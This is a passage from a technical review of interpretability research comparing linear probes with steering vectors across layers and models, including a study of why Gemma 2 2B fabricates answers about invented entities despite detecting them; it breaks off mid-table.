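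The budget controls disturbance only at the next token of neutral sentences, so two pushes with equal $K$ might still disrupt the actual task by different amounts. The size of the budget seems to matter less. With budgets from a quarter to four times the original value, the best steering direction stayed at $3\tau$ or beyond in all six combinations of model and concept.

### Where detection and steering peaked

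The ranges in this table include every direction within one standard error of the best. The last two columns compare the direction at $\lambda = \tau$, which is near the best probe, with the mean difference, whose steering effect is set to 1.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best for detection | Best for steering | Effect at τ | Effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
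| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In every row, the best steering direction is closer to the mean difference than the best detecting direction is. The mean difference is a much weaker detector, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. The weakest is Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness, which has an AUROC of 0.596, barely better than guessing, but still steers the model.

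Geometry explains most of the pattern. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect by assuming that only the part of the push along the mean difference changes behaviour. The directions at the probe end have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the side-effect budget allows a push along them that is 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which is too little to make up for the poor alignment. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. The prediction was too low for Gemma, where much of the mean difference neither detects nor steers, and for sentiment, where some of the push at right angles to the mean difference also had an effect.

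In a sweep over ten layers per model, the same order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early LLaMA layer where the truthfulness mean difference didn't steer at all. The criterion was fairly lenient because it allowed the two ranges to overlap, but they didn't overlap in 55 of the 59 cases. The 60 combinations reuse three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent. For a third concept, whether the model can reach a correct answer, the probe steered towards abstention almost as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma.

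### The best steering direction is harder to pin down

Directions closer to the mean difference tend to steer better, but the best one may not be the mean difference itself. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference in the main experiment. For sentiment, the best intermediate direction had 27 to 56 per cent more effect than the mean difference when it was chosen on one part of the held-out data and tested on another.

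Much of this gain arose because the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of each review, while steering acted on the 24-word prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56 to 31 per cent in Qwen. The same change made the direction at $\tau$ much worse at steering (last column of the table). The first sentiment result had therefore overstated how well the probe worked as a steering vector.

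Matching the texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma. Matching them meant dropping an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the effect of the mean difference by about two thirds. The direction at $\tau$ then steered 30 per cent better than the mean difference. Steering still peaked further along the family than detection did.

Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating the hidden state towards a direction instead of adding a vector to it. In the four combinations where the rotation was strong enough to reach the budget, steering again peaked closer to the mean difference than detection did. But for truthfulness, an intermediate direction now steered better than the mean difference, by 73 per cent in LLaMA and 40 per cent in Qwen. Some of that advantage may be an artefact, because their method rotated states further on task texts than on the neutral text used to set the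 budget, mainly for the intermediate directions. The best steering direction also varied with the layer.

### Carrying directions to another model

A probe and a steering vector also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same neutral texts through two models, A and B, and fitted a matrix $M_{A\to B}$ (plus a constant) that predicts B's hidden state from A's. A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement in A's hidden state, so the matrix maps it to $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$ in B. A probe with weights $w$ scores A's states, so to use it on B we first have to map B's state back to A, which amounts to using $M_{B\to A}^\top w$ as a probe in B.

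The distinction matters when transferring a probe from one model to another. Probes transferred to Gemma with the rule for probes kept 86 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe, but those transferred with the rule for steering vectors kept at most 17 per cent.

Three models and two concepts give twelve transfers. When each direction was moved by its proper rule, probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, and mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the target's own steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of the 12 transfers. This suggests that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is weak. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to call a share of 80 per cent or more strong and one below 50 per cent weak. By those thresholds, only one transfer favoured the probe,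 two were strong for both, and nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between 50 and 80 per cent.

The two shares also measure different things. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a probe near that ceiling can lose much of its separation between classes with little drop in AUROC. Probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of the separation itself, and in 9 of the 12 transfers this was a larger share than steering kept of its effect. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

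*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) describes adding probe weights to a hidden state as a "type mismatch", because the weights are a function that scores states, not a displacement between them. It proposes dual steering for the final layer, where the hidden state directly determines the next-token probabilities. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector. Dual steering averages these vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, adds the probe's weights to that average, and then looks for a hidden state that produces the new average.

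Park and colleagues used a probe for third-person verb forms to steer Gemma-3-4B from "maintain" to "maintains". Ordinary steering and dual steering both raised the probability of the target form, but ordinary steering shifted much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it more directly between the verb forms. A probe's weights can therefore be useful for steering after a suitable conversion. However, they tested this only at the final layer, and most steering is applied at earlier layers.

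### Probes that rely on quiet directions

The gap becomes extreme when a probe has no regularisation at all. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, a NeurIPS 2026 workshop paper, studied probes that predict a number rather than a class. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Along any principal direction $v$ of the hidden states (one of a set of perpendicular directions along which the states vary independently of each other), the weight is

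$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the state's position along $v$ and the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$ and $n$ is the number of examples. With a yes/no target, this gives the same family of directions as the regularised discriminant, apart from the scale of $\lambda$.

Dividing by a tiny variance can give a large weight to a direction unrelated to the target. In a sample of 8,000 examples, such a direction still has a small covariance with the target by chance, about $\sigma_v/89$ if $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation along the direction and the target has a standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, a direction with $\sigma_v = 1$ gets a weight of about 0.011 and one with $\sigma_v = 0.001$ gets a weight of about 11, so the directions with the least variance dominate the probe. With a penalty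 of $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the two weights shrink to about 0.005 and 0.00001.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They took the hidden state for someone born in the 1920s and replaced its coordinate along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the 1980s. They also tested a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, for which they could calculate the correct prediction after any intervention. As a reference, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions by directly optimising the result of the swap.

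| Model and method | Prediction error of probe | Error after intervention | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |
| Small model, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small model, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
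| Small model, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |

The probes without a penalty are the best at prediction but the worst for control. In Llama, swapping along the unpenalised direction leaves the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention.

Ordinary overfitting explains part of the Llama result. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's hardly changed. Checking accuracy on new examples would have caught the problem. The same check would not catch it on the small model, where the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences but had almost no effect when used for steering. The small model's quiet directions carry real information about the target that the model doesn't use.

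The interventions also differed in size. In Llama, a typical swap along the unpenalised direction was about 13 times smaller than one along the ridge direction, because states vary so little along the unpenalised direction. Swaps of this size are a fair test of whether the model relies on natural variation along that direction, but they don't show what a larger change would do.

Emneby and colleagues recommend fitting probes with a range of penalties and keeping the one whose direction controls the output best. Accuracy alone is not enough to choose the penalty, because accuracy on the fitting data is always highest with the smallest penalty. As the penalty grew, interventions worked better at first and then worse. The ridge probes selected this way lay within 29 degrees of the DAS directions, although causal information was used only to choose among about a dozen penalties. Even so, the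 best ridge probe only halved the error in Llama, and the evidence comes from one language model and one attribute.

### When a direction passes the test for the wrong reason

Choosing directions by intervention can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method can pass an intervention test by combining a direction that only detects with an unrelated one that only steers.

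In English, a subject's gender doesn't affect whether its verb is singular or plural. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state records gender, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and a second coordinate, which is 0 for both, controls the verb. The two states have different positions along the diagonal between these axes only because of gender. Moving the "man" state to the "woman" state's position along this diagonal adds (1, 1) to it. This raises the verb coordinate by 1 and can turn "is" into "are", making it look as if the model chose verbs by gender.

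Sutter and colleagues found such a combination in Pythia-1b, a small open model, by training a slightly more flexible version of DAS. Their proof for ordinary DAS, which only rotates the space, requires stricter conditions. Choosing among a few ridge penalties gives much less freedom to construct such a combination, because every candidate was fitted to detect the target.

Sutter and colleagues also found a more plausible-looking case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Swapping along a learned direction changed the tens digit as if the model had carried a one, or failed to. But when they deleted the two-dimensional subspace containing that direction, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent, so the model can add almost as well without it. They acknowledge that another part of the network could have compensated for the deletion. Someone could still use the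 direction to change the answer, but it is poor evidence of how the model carries.

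## Is the layer that reads best also the layer that steers best?

Anyone who reads or changes a hidden state has to choose a layer as well as a direction. Testing a probe at every layer takes little compute, because one run of the model on each example yields the hidden states of all the layers. Testing a steering vector takes much more, because the model has to generate new text for every layer and strength. A common shortcut is therefore to steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate.

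*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut on emotion in three omni models and rejected it. The results show that the layer with the highest probe accuracy can be a very poor place to steer, but they are much weaker evidence for the 26-fold gap and the universal steering zone that the paper also reports.

### How they read and steered emotion

The team collected 25 texts, 25 sound clips and 25 images for each of five emotions (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness). For every sample and layer, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens and rescaled the result so that a few dominant directions didn't outweigh the rest. They then trained a linear probe on one kind of input and tested it on another. They compare steering with the average accuracy of probes trained on sound or images and tested on text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this average reached about 56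 per cent, where guessing gives 20. A probe trained and tested on text alone might peak at a different layer.

The steering direction is the mean difference between samples of one emotion and neutral samples. The team removed the parts of it that lie along the two directions in which all the samples vary most, and scaled what was left to length one. They added this vector $v$ while the model wrote:

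$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert v.$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the hidden state, so $\alpha = 0.12$ means the added vector is 12 per cent as long as the hidden state. The model continued 30 neutral prompts. A separate classifier, trained to recognise emotion in English text and with no access to the hidden states, scored the continuations. The steering effect is the average rise in the probability the classifier gave to the target emotion.

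The table gives the results for joy in Qwen2.5-Omni. The model's 28 layers are numbered from 0, so layer 27, where the probe peaks, is the last.

| Layers pushed | Change in joy probability | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

### Where does the factor of 26 come from?

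The ratio is 0.549 divided by 0.021, so it compares four pushes with one. The smaller number is also indistinguishable from zero, which makes the ratio close to meaningless. If the true effect at layer 27 were at the top of its interval, the ratio would be about four.

In the like-for-like comparison, a single push at layer 18 has seven times the effect of one at layer 27, but the two intervals overlap and the one for layer 18 just includes zero. Wang and colleagues argue that the position of the layers matters more than their number. However, moving the single push from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.13, and pushing at three more layers adds another 0.40, so about three quarters of the gap appears only when the number of layers changes. Four late layers, say 24 to 27, would have been a fairer comparison with the four that the team chose.

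Pushing at more than one layer may help because a single push fades. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a push along a probe's weights at one layer disappeared within a few layers and didn't change the model's behaviour, while pushes across a range of layers lasted to the output.

A sweep over all 28 layers, with 16,800 generated texts, is better evidence that the choice of layer matters. Pushing at a single layer did almost nothing in the first six layers or the last three. The effect peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.19), while the peaks for anger (+0.08, layer 17) and sadness (+0.04, layer 20) were small. When GPT-5.5 judged the four-layer pushes on 150 prompts, joy rose by 0.25 but anger and sadness rose by only about 0.02 each. The experiment is mostly evidence about joy, for which the effect also held when the prompt contained speech (+0.67) or an image (+0.33).

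### Do the peaks fall in the same place in other models?

Depth in this table runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. The steering peaks are averages over joy, anger and sadness.

| Model | Best probing layer (depth) | Best steering layer (depth) | Correlation of the two curves | Joy effect, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 | +0.55 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 | +0.42 |
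| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 | +0.02 |

Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues decided to count reading and steering as separate if their curves across layers correlated below 0.30 or peaked at least five layers apart. In all three models, the peaks were at least five layers apart, but the correlation was at least 0.30. Layers that read better therefore tend to steer better, even though the layer that reads best is not the one that steers best.

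A probe's peak layer is also less informative than it looks, because accuracy is often nearly flat around it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, choosing the earliest layer where the probe reached 95 per cent of its peak accuracy would have picked layer 20, the best steering layer. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar plateau when they probed for whether a model can reach a correct answer. The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its maximum in LLaMA and Qwen, and within 0.03 in Gemma, from three eighths of the way through the network onward.

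The three steering peaks lie between 0.48 and 0.74 of the network's depth, and the team calls this zone an architectural invariant. But three depths drawn at random would fall within a range that narrow about one time in six. MiniCPM's peak is also weak evidence, because steering at four layers in and around the zone had no measurable effect on joy in that model. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that emotion vectors added at the image tokens of three other models worked best earlier, at about 0.25 to 0.50 of the depth. They also warn that scaling each push to the length of the hidden state doesn't make pushes at different layers comparable.

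In MiniCPM the peaks come in the reverse order, with the probe's peak nine layers before the steering peak. A simple correction, such as always steering a few layers before the probe's best layer, therefore won't work for every model.

### Formed but not yet committed

Wang and colleagues explain the gap by timing. In their account, steering works once the model has formed a representation of the emotion but before it has settled on a word. To find out when the word appears, they used the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the hidden state at a middle layer and applies the model's own last steps to it:

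$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell),$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the final rescaling and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits. The result is a ranking of tokens as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, and it detects only information that already points towards an output token. It can misread middle layers, because the final rescaling was fitted to the last layer's states.

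In 90 runs on emotional prompts, the word for the emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary until layer 22, then jumped to the top two at layer 23. The team reports that steering works best earlier, at layer 19, and that the probe nears its maximum at layer 20. By layer 27, on this account, steering comes too late.

The order of the first two events is doubtful, because the team places the steering peak at layer 18, 19 or 20 in different analyses. The failure at layer 27 also has a simpler explanation. Layer 27 is the last layer, so only the rescaling and the output matrix follow it. Adding the vector there raises some tokens' logits and lowers others, and no later layer can carry the change to other positions in the text. The writing becomes more joyful only if the vector happens to raise the logits of joyful words.

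The team also turned its account into a formula:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\, p_\ell - \theta)\times\max(0,\, L - \ell - \tau),$$

where $p_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the last layer. Steering needs accuracy above $\theta$ and more than $\tau$ layers still to come. With both constants fitted separately to each model, the formula places the peak correctly in Qwen2.5-Omni, one layer off in Phi-4 and nine layers off in MiniCPM. Two adjustable constants for one peak make the successes unimpressive and the failure more telling.

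Cho and Park's experiment also supports a lower limit on depth, since pushing the answer did almost nothing at a layer where a probe couldn't yet read it. The upper limit seems to depend on the task. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, which covers questions with one-word answers, steering worked only after the answer had begun to show up in the logit lens. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. Steering from London towards Paris failed at layer 13 but worked at layer 22, where the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". In four of five groups of questions, the layer with the highest lens accuracy was the best steering layer or practically as good.

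These results may be compatible. Changing a one-word answer only requires raising the score of one token, which steering at a late layer can do directly. A joyful tone over 80 tokens requires many different words, and later layers have to compute which ones fit. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by steering the same concept in both kinds of task.

### Readable before causal, in training time

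Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, claims that representations "become readable before they become causal", where "before" means earlier in training, not in an earlier layer. Xun studied Pythia, a family of open language models with published training snapshots, in six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The study used four types of task and eight snapshots of each size, from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

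For each combination, Xun trained a probe for the correct answer and measured how well the model's own logits distinguished that answer. In the third test, Xun scaled the probe's weights to length one, added them to the hidden state, and compared the change in the answer's score with the change from adding random vectors of the same length.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first snapshot onward, in every model size. The models' own outputs improved slowly, with the largest model going from 0.524 to 0.909. Steering hardly worked. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and snapshot, its effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random pushes. Four of the other five effects were negative, all in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

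The data therefore give stronger support to the claim that the representations become readable than to the claim that they do so before becoming causal, because in these models they never reliably became causal. Xun hypothesized in advance how the onset would shift with model size and with training time, but the results on both were indeterminate. A replication on two OLMo-2 models was weak.

The null results also have limits. Sadeghi and Becker found that probe weights are often poor steering vectors, so steering with a mean difference might have worked better. The largest effect was 0.016, while the noise floor in the two biggest models was about 0.03, so a small real effect in those models could have gone unnoticed. Xun reports that stronger steering didn't help. The near-perfect probes also need checking, because at step 1,000 a model has completed less than 1 per cent of its training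 and its outputs are close to guessing. The probes may be picking up something simple in the wording of the prompts.

### Choosing a layer in practice

Separation between classes can still narrow the search for a steering layer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ranked layers by how many standard deviations separate the two classes along the difference between their means, which is also the direction they used for steering. This differs from ranking layers by the accuracy of the best probe, which may use another direction. They tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three text models.

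| Task and source of the vector | Share of best gain, top layer | Share of best gain, best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last response token | 33% | 90% |

The figures are medians. Testing three layers took 15 steered runs, compared with 110 for a full sweep. Hundia and colleagues did not compare their ranking with steering at a fixed middle layer, so part of its success may come from middle layers being generally good places to steer.

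The answer varies between models. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studied language models that refine all the words of a text in parallel. In one, layer 8 was best for reading and layers 5 to 7 were best for steering, while a sister model trained with a different objective had no such gap. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) tried to reduce speech recognisers' errors by pushing the hidden states of one group of speakers towards those of a group with fewer errors. In Whisper, the probe for a speaker's sex peaked at layer 9 and steering peaked at layer 23. In HuBERT, the probe for age peaked at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. None of the 22 retested settings cut the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points, so these steering peaks rest on small effects.

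Held-out detection accuracy is the right basis for choosing a monitor's layer, though the exact choice does not matter much where accuracy plateaus. For an intervention, a sensible start is a handful of layers from the middle of the network onward, ranked by separation along the steering direction. The final choice should depend on how much steering at each layer changes the output, compared with random pushes at the same layer. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead shortlists the three layers where probe accuracy rises fastest, but does not test that rule thoroughly.

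A system that both monitors and steers a model should also read the model's internal state before changing it. A monitor at a later layer will detect the steering whether or not it helped. In one of Bourrel and colleagues' tests on the speech recogniser Wav2Vec2, steering raised the share of male speakers' clips that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8 to 99.87 per cent, but the transcripts got slightly worse.

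## Why does a model that detects a falsehood still state it?

A small language model asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, will often name one, even though a probe on its hidden states can tell invented names from real ones without error. Two experiments from 2026 examine this gap between what the probe detects and what the model answers. One compares whole directions in the hidden states, and the other splits a probe's direction into small features. In both, much of the signal the probe reads has little effect on the answer, but the gap is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers.

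### Invented countries and perfect detection

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* describes tests by a team at Alomana on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and hidden states of 2,304 numbers. The team asked the model about invented capitals, molecules and treaties, and about real ones as controls. The model made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things.

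A linear probe separated the invented names from the real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. The output of a single attention head separated them equally well. The team also used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active for 88 per cent of the invented names and none of the real ones.

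Perfect separation doesn't prove that the model holds the information that Norlandia doesn't exist. The length of the name's input vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83 per cent of cases correctly. Invented names may contain unusual word pieces, so the probe could partly be detecting how odd a name looks. The team replies that the same attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. That points to a graded signal of familiarity, which a monitor could use, although an unfamiliar name can belong to a real place.

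### Two directions made from lists of words

To compare detection with control, the team built a direction for each from the rows of the output matrix. Each row belongs to one token, and adding it to the final hidden state raises that token's logit. The team averaged the rows $W_t$ for one list of tokens, $A$, subtracted the average for another list, $B$, and scaled the result to length one:

$$d \propto \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A} W_t \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B} W_t.$$

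| Direction | Tokens it raises | Tokens it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The idea is that the first word of an answer indicates what kind of answer will follow. "Unfortunately" usually opens a non-answer, and "The" opens a confident claim. The detection direction comes from a list of words, yet it separated invented entities from real ones about as well as the probe did.

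The two directions have a cosine of 0.12, so they are about 83 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so the team calls 0.12 a small but real alignment. The cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four chat models from three families, and the team suggests that this alignment is a general pattern in language models.

The word lists could produce much of that regularity by themselves. They share three tokens: both directions raise "I", both lower "The", and they treat "It" in opposite ways. Suppose that the rows for different tokens were all perpendicular and equally long. Each shared token would then contribute 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the dot product, with a minus sign for "It", and the cosine would be

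$$\frac{0.05+0.05-0.05}{\sqrt{0.4\times 0.5}}\approx 0.11.$$

The team used the same lists for every model, so a cosine of this size would appear in every model even if the models had nothing else in common.

A second comparison avoids the problem by using the mean difference between invented and real entities, which is also a perfect detector. Its cosine is −0.06 with the refusal direction and only 0.11 with the hand-picked detection direction. Many different directions can detect the same property, so the angle between any one of them and the refusal direction does not measure how far apart detection and control are.

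### Pushing the model towards refusal

The team then added these directions to the hidden state at layers 20 to 25 while the model wrote. Adding the mean difference made the model fabricate more. Amplifying the sparse-autoencoder feature by a factor of up to 50 produced no extra refusals, and switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the two groups had no effect.

Pushing along the hand-picked detection direction cut fabrication on 100 invented entities from about 70 to 40 per cent, and the model refused none of 50 real questions. The improvement probably comes more from the word lists than from detection. Near the end of the network, the push raises the logit of "Unfortunately" and lowers that of "The", and a sentence that opens with "Unfortunately" is likely to continue as a refusal.

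Next, the team tilted the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal:

$$d_{\mathrm{rot}} = \cos 15^\circ\, d_{\mathrm{det}} + \sin 15^\circ\, d_\perp \approx 0.97\,d_{\mathrm{det}} + 0.26\,d_\perp,$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction, scaled to length one. The test used 115 harder questions.

| Questions | Number | No push | Rotated push |
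|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented ("the capital of Karvistan") | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Subtly invented ("Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?") | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Real and easy | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Real but obscure | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real but invented-sounding (Vanuatu) | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

Refusals of subtle fakes rose from 4 to 18 out of 30, but the model also wrongly refused one of the 55 real questions. The change is useful, but we can't tell whether the rotation caused it, because the team didn't report results for the unrotated direction on these questions. In the smaller trial they used to choose the angle, the model refused 12 of 20 invented entities without a push, 17 with the unrotated push and 18 with the push rotated by 15 degrees. The team acknowledges that this trial was too small to single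 out an angle.

The effect also depends on the model. Gemma 2 9B has nearly the same cosine as the smaller Gemma model, but the push had little effect on it. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused to answer questions about every invented entity without any push, and Qwen2.5 1.5B refused for about 40 per cent of them.

### A behaviour that one direction does control

The paper contrasts fabrication with output format. When asked for JSON, a data format that begins here with a brace, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped it in a code fence, which begins with three backticks. The team subtracted the output row for the backticks from the row for the brace. The resulting direction separated fenced from unfenced output, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the fence every time without harming the answers to simple sums. None of 100 random directions affected the fence.

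Here the same direction can both monitor and steer the behaviour, largely because of how it is defined. The model fences its output by choosing one of these two tokens over the other, and near the end of the network the direction measures the gap between their logits. When the team instead computed a mean difference between fenced and unfenced runs, it was nearly perpendicular to the steering direction, as it was for fabrication. Fencing, which is easy to steer, and fabrication, which is hard to steer, therefore give similar cosines when measured the same way.

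For this reason, the team rejects the cosine as a predictor of steerability. They propose testing whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The steering direction for format detects it with an AUROC close to 1, while the refusal direction detects fabrication with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This test requires an experiment on each behaviour and can't be done from the model's weights alone.

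### Does copying the name drown out the signal?

The team attributes the fabrication to the model's tendency to copy the entity's name, which overwhelms the detection signal. At layer 25, the logit lens gives "Nor", the start of "Norlandia", a probability of about 99 per cent. The part of the hidden state perpendicular to the detection direction is typically 12 times as long as the part along it. Deleting the part along the detection direction leaves the prediction of "Nor" essentially unchanged.

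But a reply that starts with "Nor" can go on to explain that Norlandia is fictional, so a model that predicts this token has not yet fabricated anything. The team also found that the imbalance is even greater for real entities, so it can't be what distinguishes the failures. One part in 12 is also not a small share for a single direction, because a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically account for about one part in 48.

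Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, give a more specific account of the same model, and their results count against a general split between detection and control. They searched sparse autoencoders at every layer for features that activate on a name when the model can't recall facts about it, across basketball players, films, cities and songs. The best features appeared in the middle layers, from about layer 9. Adding the direction of the top "unknown entity" feature made the chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Refusals fell sharply when they edited the model's weights so that no layer could write to that direction.

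One route from the "unknown" feature to the answer runs through some attention heads in later layers that move facts from the name to the end of the prompt. A push along this feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, and a push along a "known entity" feature increased it. With the second push, the model invented details about a basketball player who doesn't exist. If recognition works mainly by controlling this retrieval, a push at layers 20 to 25 comes too late to affect much of the retrieval.

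The two sets of pushes differ in more than their layer. Ferrando and colleagues used vectors about twice as long as the hidden state itself. This is a very large disturbance, although they compared the results with pushes along ten random features. Their weight edit is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a choice of strength. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, but Gemma 2 2B has at least one direction that both identifies unfamiliar names and influences refusal. The failure of the Alomana team's layer 22 feature is therefore evidence about that feature, not about detection signals in general.

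Chat training seems to create the link between recognition and refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base model, which was not trained to refuse, and suggest that later training repurposed them. The Alomana team's measurements fit this. In the base model, real entities lay 23.2 units further along the hand-picked "cautious" direction than invented ones, but after chat training the invented ones lay 49.8 units further along it than the real ones. A likely explanation for the Norlandia puzzle is that chat training linked recognition to refusal only partly in Gemma 2 2B and more completely in Llama 3.2 1B, but nobody has yet traced the connection in both models.

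### Splitting a truth probe into features

Fabrication comes from missing knowledge. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a model that often had the knowledge but was told to answer incorrectly. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements about subjects such as cities and inventors and compared its logits for "True" and "False". An existing truth probe, with weights $w$, still separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98. They wanted to know which parts of the probe's direction affect the answer.

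A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features approximates the hidden state as a sum, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its activation, or how strongly it fires. The probe's score is then roughly

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

The first ranking orders the features by $|w^\top d_i|$, which measures how strongly the probe responds to each unit of a feature's activation. The second orders them by their influence on the answer, measured as the average size of $\partial M/\partial f_i$, where $M$ is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". This derivative is the rate at which $M$ changes as feature $i$ becomes more active.

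Of the 100 features with the greatest weight in the probe, 12 are also among the 100 with the greatest influence on the answer. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the two rankings are related, but most of their top features differ.

To test this directly, Tiwari and colleagues removed a set of features $S$ from the state,

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i\in S} f_i d_i,$$

and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 "shared" features, which rank high on both lists, flipped 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. An equal number of "probe-only" features flipped 6 per cent, and random features flipped 1 per cent. The fair comparison is 13 per cent against 6, because the 27 per cent required more than three times as many features. The gap was smaller still, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them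 on the other.

To check for general damage to the model, the team measured coherence, the share of outputs that were still "True" or "False", and it stayed at 100 per cent. A badly damaged model could pass this test by guessing between the two words, but the 16 shared features made up only 5.7 per cent of the hidden state's length, which makes such damage less likely.

The next table compares sets of 16 features with the whole probe direction, which the team tested in a separate run.

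| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
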